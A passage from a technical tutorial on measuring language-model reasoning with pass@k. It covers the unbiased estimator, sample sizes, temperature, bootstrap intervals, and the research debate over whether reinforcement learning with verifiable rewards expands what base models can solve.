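|---|---|---|
| avg@8 | 0.25 | two of the eight answers are correct |
| pass@8 | 1 | at least one answer is correct |
| Majority vote | 0 | the most common answer is 6 |
| Best-of-8 | 0 or 1 | it depends on whether the scoring model picks a 7 |

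The gaps are large on real benchmarks too. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. The model scored 23.1% on pass@1 (the same as avg@16 here), 26.7% with majority voting and 40.0% on pass@16.

Pass@k is what best-of-k would score if the selector always recognised a correct answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured how far a realistic selector falls short. Their programming model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the program's tests chose the answer, but only 44.5% when the sample with the highest average token log-probability was chosen. A user without an answer key therefore can't expect to get the pass@k score.

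Pass@k on mathematics also counts lucky guesses. If a model reaches the right short answer by bad reasoning 1% of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%. Pass@k is also easy to confuse with pass^k, a reliability measure that gives the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.9$, pass@8 is almost 1 and pass^8 is 0.43.

### The unbiased estimator

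Evaluators don't know $p$. The most direct method is to draw $k$ answers per problem and record whether any is correct. This gives the right result on average, but each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the score is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n$ answers, with $n \geq k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. They then use

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

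There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those choices contain only wrong answers. The formula gives the share of choices that contain at least one correct answer. If fewer than $k$ answers are wrong, every choice includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

The estimator is unbiased because any particular set of $k$ answers consists of $k$ independent attempts, which all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected fraction of sets that fail is therefore also $(1-p)^k$, even though the sets overlap.

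Suppose 2 of 16 answers are correct and we want pass@8:

$$1-\frac{\binom{14}{8}}{\binom{16}{8}} = 1-\frac{3003}{12870} = 0.767$$

The tempting shortcut is to estimate $p$ as $c/n$ and put it into the definition, which gives

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{16}\right)^8 = 0.656$$

This plug-in formula corresponds to drawing eight answers from the sixteen with replacement, so the same answer can come up more than once. Eight draws include only about 6.5 different answers on average, which leaves fewer chances to include a correct one.

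It may look as though the shortcut is right here, since a model with $p = 1/8$ really does have a pass@8 of 0.656. But that model won't get exactly 2 of 16 every time:

| Correct out of 16 | Chance if $p = 1/8$ | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 0.500 | 0.403 |
| 2 | 28.9% | 0.767 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 19.3% | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.962 | 0.900 |
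| Average over all outcomes | | 0.656 | 0.574 |

On average the plug-in formula is 8 points too low. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, so a model can seem better just because someone drew more samples from it. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when $n$ is more than five times $k$.

The binomial coefficients can be enormous ($\binom{512}{256}$ has 153 digits), so software should multiply small factors instead:

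$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

With 2 correct answers out of 16, this is $(1-\frac{8}{15})(1-\frac{8}{16}) = 0.233$, as before.

### Why two curves can cross

A model can lead another on pass@1 and trail it on pass@64. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Model A solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05, and model B with probabilities 0.95 and 0.

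| $k$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.666 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.981 | 0.500 |

Model A overtakes model B at $k = 3$. On the first problem, B leads by 0.45 at $k = 1$ but has almost no lead at $k = 64$, because both models are almost certain to have solved it by then. On the second, A's chance of success rises from 5% at $k = 1$ to 96% at $k = 64$. Pass@1 is higher for models that solve problems reliably, while pass@k at large $k$ depends almost entirely on the problems a model rarely solves.

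This can happen even if B occasionally solves the second problem. If it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, B's pass@64 would still be only 0.53, although it would reach 0.99 by $k = 4{,}096$. A curve that has flattened out at $k = 64$ therefore doesn't show that the model can't solve the remaining problems.

Zero correct answers don't show that a model's success rate on a problem is zero. A model that fails all 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 hard problems on which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts. When they drew another 128 answers per problem, the model solved 19% of the problems.

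### How many samples to draw

When $n = k$, there is only one way to choose $k$ answers, so the estimator goes back to scoring each problem 0 or 1. With more samples, it averages over many overlapping sets of $k$ answers. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, a 2026 study of diffusion language models, bounds the remaining noise by assuming that every problem has the most unfavourable success probability, and concludes that $n$ between $2k$ and $4k$ is stable enough.

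The same kind of calculation for two benchmark sizes, using an approximation that works for large $k$, gives these 95% margins in percentage points:

| Samples per problem | 500 problems | 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| $n = k$ | ±4.4 | ±17.9 |
| $n = 2k$ | ±2.8 | ±11.6 |
| $n = 4k$ | ±1.9 | ±7.9 |
| $n = 10k$ | ±1.2 | ±4.9 |

Actual margins are usually smaller because the model solves many problems almost every time or almost never. On MATH-500, $2k$ is probably enough to detect a difference of five points, but not one or two. On a single year of AIME, even $4k$ leaves a lot of noise.

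Many published curves don't meet this standard at their largest values of $k$. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which made pass@k central to the debate over reinforcement learning, set $n$ to the largest $k$ it plotted, which was 128 for MATH-500. The last point on each curve is therefore the noisiest relative to what more sampling could achieve, and readers use that point to see which model ends up ahead.

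Labiad and colleagues checked how much this matters by repeating their 128-sample measurement ten times on the 1,000 hard problems. The pass@128 scores had a standard deviation of 1.43 points. Applying the unbiased estimator to all 1,280 answers per problem gave 19.46%, close to the 19.0% from their original run.

It makes sense to pick the largest $k$ first and then plan for at least twice as many samples per problem. For pass@128 on MATH-500, $n = 256$ requires 128,000 answers per model. If only 128 samples per problem are feasible, reporting pass@64 is safer than pass@128.

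### Temperature changes the curve

Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which tends to lower accuracy on a single attempt but helps when only one of many attempts has to be right. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Using a single temperature for the whole pass@k curve can therefore favour one end of it.

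Yue and colleagues found that their base model did worse at temperatures above 1.0, where its text became less coherent, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. They used 0.6 for both models.

Poorly chosen sampling settings can make a method appear to help when it doesn't. An earlier paper reported that a language model finds more correct answers if another model first suggests mathematical ideas to it. Its baseline, ordinary repeated sampling, used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5, which removes much of the variety in the answers. Labiad and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH-500 with 25 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for both methods. The suggestions then lowered pass@50 in 24 of the 25 pairings, by up to 2.2 points, and raised it by 0.1 points in the other.

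As with pass@1, evaluators should tune the temperature separately for each model, on problems outside the test set. If they use a different temperature for each $k$, they should report all of them, because no single temperature produces the resulting curve.

### An interval for a difference in pass@k

The usual way to put an interval on the difference between two models is a paired bootstrap over problems:

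1. For each problem, compute the unbiased pass@k estimate for both models and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw 500 problems at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the drawn problems.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those averages as a 95% interval.

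Keeping each problem's two estimates together matters because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. If problems were drawn separately for each model, one model could get an easier set by chance, which would usually make the interval too wide.

Labiad and colleagues used this method to test a small model they had trained to write hints for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On their 1,000 hard problems, the hints raised pass@128 from 19.0% to 39.2%, a gain of 20.2 points with an interval of 17.0 to 23.4. Hints from a small model trained with a different reward beat those from an untrained 32-billion-parameter model by 1.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.6 to +4.6, so either model's hints could be better.

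Checking only whether intervals exclude zero can also make two similar results look different. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that generates most of its text with a base model and about 4% of its tokens with the trained version. On 120 AIME problems, the hybrid's pass@256 was 6.10 points above the trained model's (interval 0.82 to 11.02) and 5.86 points above the base model's (−0.33 to 10.71). The evidence for the two gains is almost equally strong, although only the first interval excludes zero.

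The bootstrap treats the 500 problems as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. Its interval includes the noise from sampling answers, because that noise is already part of the differences between problems. If the question is only how the two models compare on these exact 500 problems, the interval can be narrower. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the estimator for one problem, where $q = 1-p$:

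$$\text{Var} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left(q^{2k-r}-q^{2k}\right)$$

Here $w_r = \binom{n-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}\big/\binom{n}{k}$ is the probability that two random choices of $k$ of the $n$ answers have exactly $r$ in common. The variance of the benchmark difference is the sum of both models' variances over all problems, divided by $N^2$.

In practice, evaluators have to replace $p$ with $c/n$. If a model gets no correct answers, the estimated variance is then zero, as if the model could certainly never solve the problem. On a hard benchmark with many such problems, this interval will be too narrow. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative to ranking models by pass@k. It starts from a prior belief about each success rate and reports the range that remains plausible given the data. With a uniform prior, 0 correct out of 64 leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 4.5%.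 This range is still informative when the count is zero, but it depends on the prior, so a report should state which prior it used.

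## Read a pass@k comparison between the starting model and the trained model

In nearly every pair of models Yue and colleagues compared, the model trained with RLVR did better with one attempt per problem, but its starting model caught up and usually overtook it as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, without adding new ones. Much of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability has been about how to interpret the paper's pass@k curves.

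### The comparisons

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly used models from SimpleRLZoo, which applied GRPO directly to base models. They tested its trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training problems came from GSM8K and the MATH training set, and the reward depended only on the final answer. They also tested two models with high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B.

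The comparison used six benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and Minerva, which includes many physics problems. It used 1,024 answers per problem on the two small contests, AMC and AIME, and mostly 128 on the others. The starting and trained models got the same prompt without worked examples and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

The two models' pass@k curves usually met when $k$ was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but lost that lead as $k$ grew. Programming tasks and mathematics problems with images showed a similar pattern. In a later preliminary test, Yue and colleagues also saw it in Magistral-medium, a much stronger model that Mistral trained using only reinforcement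 learning.

To compare algorithms under equal conditions, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from the olympiad benchmark Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500:

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
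| GRPO, 300 steps | 75.4% | 96.0% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On MATH-500, the model trained for 150 steps was still a point ahead of the base model at $k = 256$, so their curves hadn't crossed. Models trained with five other algorithms also scored slightly above the base model, between 96.4% and 97.4%. After 300 and 450 steps, the base model was ahead at $k = 256$, so those curves cross at a smaller $k$.

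These gaps at $k = 256$ amount to between one and six problems. With only 256 answers per problem, chance could move the difference between two of these scores by up to about 2.5 points, so the MATH-500 result at $k = 256$ is best treated as a tie. On Omni-MATH, the trained model's 5.2-point deficit after 450 steps is harder to attribute to chance, because the same calculation gives a margin of at most 4.6 points.

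The decline with further training may come from overfitting to a small training set rather than from reinforcement learning in general. Each step used 128 problems, so 450 steps went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the unseen ones. Such overfitting could well make a model's answers less varied.

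The 40-point gain in pass@1 on MATH-500 is also inflated by a low starting score. The base model starts at 34.5%, but it scores 67.6% with greedy decoding and no chat template. Yue and colleagues note that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical responses without worked examples. Such format failures lower pass@1 but hardly affect pass@256. If a model always finds the right solution but presents it properly only half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. Training that fixes the format then looks like training that helps the model solve in one attempt the problems that previously took it several.

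### From the curves to a claim about ability

Two models can have the same pass@k while solving different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. They also listed results for part of a programming benchmark, where the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed.

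*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. The starting model solved 23.5% of them with one sample and all 29 within 64 samples. At least on easy word problems, then, a switch from wrong to right is weak evidence that the model gained a new ability.

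Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their evidence for this is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of an answer, given the problem and the earlier tokens. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

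Each model generated 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. Measured by the base model's probabilities, the trained model's answers were about as predictable as the base model's own most predictable answers.

The lists of solved problems are better evidence than the perplexity measurements, which cover only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea that the base model produces only once in 10,000 attempts. If the other tokens are ordinary, that idea raises the perplexity by less than 1%, so the solution's perplexity would look normal even though the base model would almost never write it.

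Loss of variety could also explain the crossings. A trained model usually spreads its probability over fewer answers, which lowers its pass@k at large $k$ even if its best reasoning has improved. To check this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied, by one measure, as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lower variety therefore explains part of the deficit, although a higher temperature adds variety at every token and may not restore whole approaches that training has made rare.

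Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, a stronger model. The distilled model beat the base model at every $k$ they plotted, so their method can detect an improvement at large $k$.

In answers to common questions about the paper, the researchers make a narrower claim than in their abstract. They don't say that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and they leave open whether larger models and more data would change the result. They argue that if a model finds a correct solution once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, training that draws millions of samples might discover and reinforce it, but that it almost certainly won't if the rate is one in 10 billion.

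### Guessed answers and checked reasoning

A base model can also catch up at large $k$ by guessing, since even a flawed method that is right 1% of the time will usually succeed within 256 samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Guessing probably helps base models more than trained ones, because their wrong answers are more varied.

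*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024. The problem concerns all rhombuses whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B's solution treated the rhombus as a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

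They therefore count an answer only if both the final result and the reasoning are correct, and call this measure CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). The estimator is the usual one, except that $c$ counts only answers that pass both checks. If 2 of 16 answers have the correct final result but only one of them also has sound reasoning, pass@8 is 0.767 and CoT-Pass@8 is 0.5.

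People can't read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They prompted it to go through each solution step by step, classify any errors (calculation, logic, concept, missing steps or other) and end with a yes or no. It judged each solution three times. The researchers computed the score in three ways, accepting a solution if all three verdicts were yes, if most were, or if at least one was. They also read some cases in which a model reached right answers but the judge accepted none of its reasoning.

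A comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its version after reinforcement learning, found that their ordinary pass@k curves crossed, as in Yue and colleagues' results. When a correct answer counted only if its reasoning also passed a check, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

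On MATH-500, checking the reasoning made much less difference, because the base model could solve most of the problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues suggest that the problems are either easy enough for the base model or present in its pre-training data, but they can't tell which. Guessing therefore doesn't explain why base models catch up with trained models on MATH-500, though contamination still might.

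They also prove that rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of answers with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the average relative scores in GRPO are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{flawed: } -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

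With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound reasoning scores +1.46 on average and flawed reasoning scores −0.36. As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the reward does not measure it.

This result doesn't settle the dispute, because the formula describes existing sound solutions becoming more likely, which Yue and colleagues also say happens. If no sound solution appears among the samples, training has nothing to reinforce. The effect is also incomplete. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most training problems correctly almost every time, but for a typical problem in this group, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Once every answer to a problem is correct, GRPO gets no further training signal from it, so the remaining flaws in reasoning stay.

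### How far the two sets of checks disagree

Yue and colleagues anticipate the objection about guessing and give three replies. First, the same crossings appear on programming tasks, where a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. Second, they appear on MATH-500, where many answers are roots, fractions or formulas that are hard to guess. Many other answers are small whole numbers, so this only partly answers the objection. Third, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand.

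For the manual check, they took problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts but at least once, since these are the likeliest to be lucky guesses. They counted how many had at least one correct chain of reasoning:

| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

To find guessable AIME problems, the researchers had the base model answer each one many times without showing any reasoning. They removed the problems it got right at least once but less than 5% of the time, which left 18 of the 30. The base model's AIME row also omits a seventh problem, whose solution skipped too many steps to judge.

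The manual checks show that a base model's rare successes are often genuine solutions. They are limited evidence against Wen and colleagues, because they covered a smaller model and only a handful of AIME problems. Both teams could be right if some of the larger model's correct AIME answers are guesses and the rest come from real solutions.

The language-model judge has weaknesses too, and Wen and colleagues name its use as a key limitation. Requiring three yes votes reduces false acceptances only if the verdicts are fairly independent, and the same model may well repeat its mistake when it rereads a solution. The prompt also counts missing steps as an error, so the judge could reject a short but valid solution. That would lower the score of a base model that writes tersely more than the score of a trained model that explains everything.

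In mathematics, their results also depend on the starting model. They compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the same model after reinforcement learning, and found no clear gap on AIME at large $k$, even when they checked the reasoning. They suspect that the model had already learned from distillation most of what it could learn from answer-based rewards. The advantage they found on AIME therefore applies to one 32-billion-parameter base model and may not carry over to other runs.

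### Longer training and ProRL

The best-known attempt to get past the starting model's limits is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025). According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team thought earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the model could explore properly. The team reported new reasoning patterns after long training but also acknowledged losses in pass@k.

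NVIDIA describes the training in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model, and used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and included several changes meant to keep the answers varied:

- The upper clipping limit rose from the usual 1.2 to 1.4 times a token's old probability, so that rare tokens could gain more in each update.
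- The training skipped problems that the model always solved or always failed, because they give GRPO nothing to compare.
- A small penalty kept the model close to a reference copy. When progress stalled, the team replaced the reference with a recent version of the model, so that the penalty wouldn't hold it back.
- The sampling temperature was high, at 1.2.

Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These gains don't show whether the trained model can solve problems the starting model couldn't, because pass@1 can also rise a lot on a puzzle the starting model already solves once in ten attempts.

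Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested that directly. (This is a different Wu from the one who developed the partial-prompt test.) Four of them had also worked on ProRL. They gave the model and its starting model the same number of attempts and sorted the problems by which of the two had solved them at least once. The mathematics rows use 8,192 attempts per problem and the last row mostly 2,048:

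| Problems | Both | Only ProRL | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 497 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | 131 |
| Science, programming, logic and factual questions | 1,045 | 31 | 107 | 674 |

ProRL lost far more problems than it gained. A later version, trained for longer, gained slightly more (48 in total) but lost 175. Some of these changes are noise, because a problem that a model solves about once in 8,192 attempts can be solved in one run and missed in the next. But noise should add roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, unless the starting model missed almost no problems. Across these mathematics benchmarks, the starting model missed 136 problems, and ProRL solved only 5 of them.

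Results on logic puzzles varied more. In one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles with one attempt and the starting model only 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. In a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. In three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Those three tasks are the clearest cases of expansion, although the lead could still disappear with more attempts.

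Part of ProRL's apparent advantage on puzzles came from having learned the expected answer format when it was trained on this collection of puzzles. The starting model often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the grader rejected. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and made the grader more tolerant before comparing the two models. The three cases of expansion remained after these changes.

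Wu and colleagues suggest that in these tasks training makes the model better at combining steps that it could already do separately. For example, if a puzzle needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the puzzle about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the puzzle 36% of the time, even though no single step is new. Whether to call this a new ability is largely a choice of words, and most human learning could also be described as combining things the learner could already do.

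Other experiments with long training gave different results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that continuing for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised single-attempt accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient grading, which largely rules out format as the cause. This result does not establish what happens at large $k$. When Wu and colleagues followed a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO training, its pass@256 fell from 99.2% to 97.8% on MATH-500 and from 88.0% to 79.7% on OlympiadBench. ProRL's changes may prevent some of this decline, but none of these experiments isolates which changes are responsible.

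Which model leads can also depend on the largest number of attempts tested. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, another model that adds reinforcement learning to a distilled one, beat its starting model on most versions of a programming benchmark with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues tested the same pair on the two latest versions with 2,048 attempts, and the starting model was level or slightly ahead (62.8% to 62.5%, and 64.1% to 63.4%). This is a good reason not to assume that the earlier lead lasts as attempts increase, but it doesn't prove that the curves cross between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, because the two teams may have used different settings.

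Supervised fine-tuning provides a useful comparison on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, with fine-tuning on solutions and with DAPO:

| Attempts | Fine-tuning | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2% | 85.0% |
| 8 | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 16 | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 256 | 99.0% | 95.2% |

The two curves cross between 8 and 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model scored 96.4%, the fine-tuned model solved 13 more problems than the base model, and the DAPO model solved 6 fewer. As with distillation, training on someone else's solutions extended the range of problems the model could solve, which training on its own solutions mostly failed to do.

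### Why MATH-500 has almost no room for new problems

The starting model in the ProRL comparison failed to solve only two MATH-500 problems in 8,192 attempts each. Training could therefore raise its score at that $k$ by at most 0.4 points, but could lower it by almost 100. When the starting score is this close to the maximum, the test can detect losses but hardly any gains.

To create that room, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built MATH-Beyond from problems that small open models fail even with 1,024 attempts. They proceeded as follows:

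1. Combine two public training sets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, for a total of 53,682 problems.
2. Keep only self-contained problems with whole-number answers, so that the grader has less chance to go wrong. This left 34,515.
3. Discard problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and take a random sample of the rest.
4. Have two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, try each problem twice, and keep it only if at least one reproduced the listed answer. This removed many problems with wrong answer keys.
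5. Remove exact copies of problems in MATH-500 and other common benchmarks. This left 184.
6. Draw 1,024 answers to each problem from 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The full benchmark consists of the 181 of these problems that at least one of the 21 models failed. All eleven models that the team classed as base models, including two distilled ones, failed a core set of 41. The problems aren't especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their human difficulty on a ten-point scale, giving a median of 4 and no more than 6.5 to any problem in the core set.

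To test a trained model, a researcher uses the problems that its own starting model failed. The share that the trained model solves within 1,024 attempts is its expansion rate:

| Trained model | Method | Problems its starting model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
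| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

Longer ProRL training raised the count only from 9 to 11 problems. Skywork did considerably better, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues think this may be because its training encouraged more exploration. They warn that the distilled models aren't directly comparable, since their training differed in many ways.

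The low rates for DeepScaleR and ProRL are striking because both models trained on the DeepScaleR problems, from which part of the benchmark comes. This is probably because GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one during training. If a model solves a problem once in 3,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only about 0.5% of the time. In the other 99.5%, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It can then improve on that problem only through what it learns from other problems.

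Even the low rates may overstate the expansion. The researchers chose the problems because the starting model had failed them in one run of 1,024 attempts, and it would probably solve some of them in a second run. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 36% chance of going unsolved in the first run, and then a 64% chance of being solved in the second. Labiad and colleagues saw this effect when their model solved 19% of its "unsolved" problems on a second set of attempts.

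An expansion rate should be compared with what the starting model scores on a fresh set of attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tell users to run this test and expect a result near zero, but their table doesn't report it. The 5 to 10% expansion rates for the smaller models could therefore include a good deal of luck. The gap between Skywork and the distilled models is too large for luck to explain.

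### What each pattern supports

If the trained model has a higher pass@1 and the two models tie at large $k$, training has made correct answers more frequent on problems that the starting model could already solve. The cause could be better reasoning, better formatting or easier recall of memorised solutions, and pass@k can't distinguish between these. On MATH-500, the tie is also weak evidence about whether training added new abilities, because the starting model may already be within a few problems of the maximum score at large $k$.

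A crossing is evidence that the trained model has become less likely to solve some problems. The strength of that evidence depends on the gap after the crossing, which should be reported with an uncertainty interval, and on whether both models were sampled at a suitable temperature. It also helps to list the problems that only the starting model solved and read its correct answers to them. If most are guesses, the trained model makes fewer lucky guesses but may not have lost any ability. If they contain sound solutions, the loss is real at that number of attempts.

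When the trained model leads at every $k$, it may have learned to solve problems that the starting model could not, but other explanations need to be ruled out first. The starting model might hardly ever produce an answer that the grader can read, or the post-training data might contain the test problems. If the lead remains after better prompts, a second grader and a search of the training data, it supports the claim that training expanded the set of problems the model can solve, but only up to the largest $k$ tested. The evidence would be stronger if the lead also held on problems that the starting model failed in two separate runs, because it may fail some problems in a single run by bad luck.

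A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. After 8,192 failures, the upper limit is about 0.04%. The AceReason team reported four AIME 2024 problems that their trained model solved and its starting model failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues sampled more from the starting model, it solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120, so none of the four was beyond its ability.

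A gain in pass@1 is valuable even if no new problem becomes solvable, and Yue and colleagues themselves call RLVR highly useful in practice. If a model solves a problem 12% of the time, it needs 24 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, and someone then has to identify it. With an answer key or a set of program tests, that may be practical. A person asking a question whose answer they don't know usually sees only one attempt, so a rise from 12% to 96% turns a useless model into a reliable one for them.

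## Put error bars on a difference in accuracy

A two-point gain in pass@1 on MATH-500 amounts to ten more problems solved. A model's score can change by that much without further training if it is tested on different problems or its answers are sampled again. To judge a small gain, a reader needs to know how large these changes usually are.

The standard error measures it. If a model gives one answer to each of $N$ problems and gets a share $p$ of them right, then

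$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.5 points on the original 5,000 test problems. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for a score of 85% on MATH-500 is roughly 82% to 88%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and printing the standard error in brackets next to each score.

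The squared standard error of the difference between two separately reported scores is the sum of their squared standard errors. For two models near 85% on 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so a gain would have to reach 4.4 points, or 22 problems, for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Many published gains are smaller than that. Much better methods are available when both models answered the same problems.

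### Noise from the problems and noise from the answers

The formula combines two kinds of noise. If $p_i$ is the chance that the model solves problem $i$ on one attempt, and $\bar p$ is the average of these chances, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The sum with $(p_i-\bar p)^2$ comes from the choice of problems, since some are easier than others. The sum with $p_i(1-p_i)$ comes from sampling the answers. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores about 50%, with the same standard error as a model that solves every problem half the time. The first model's noise comes entirely from the choice of problems and the second's entirely from sampling, so sampling more answers per problem reduces the noise only for the second.

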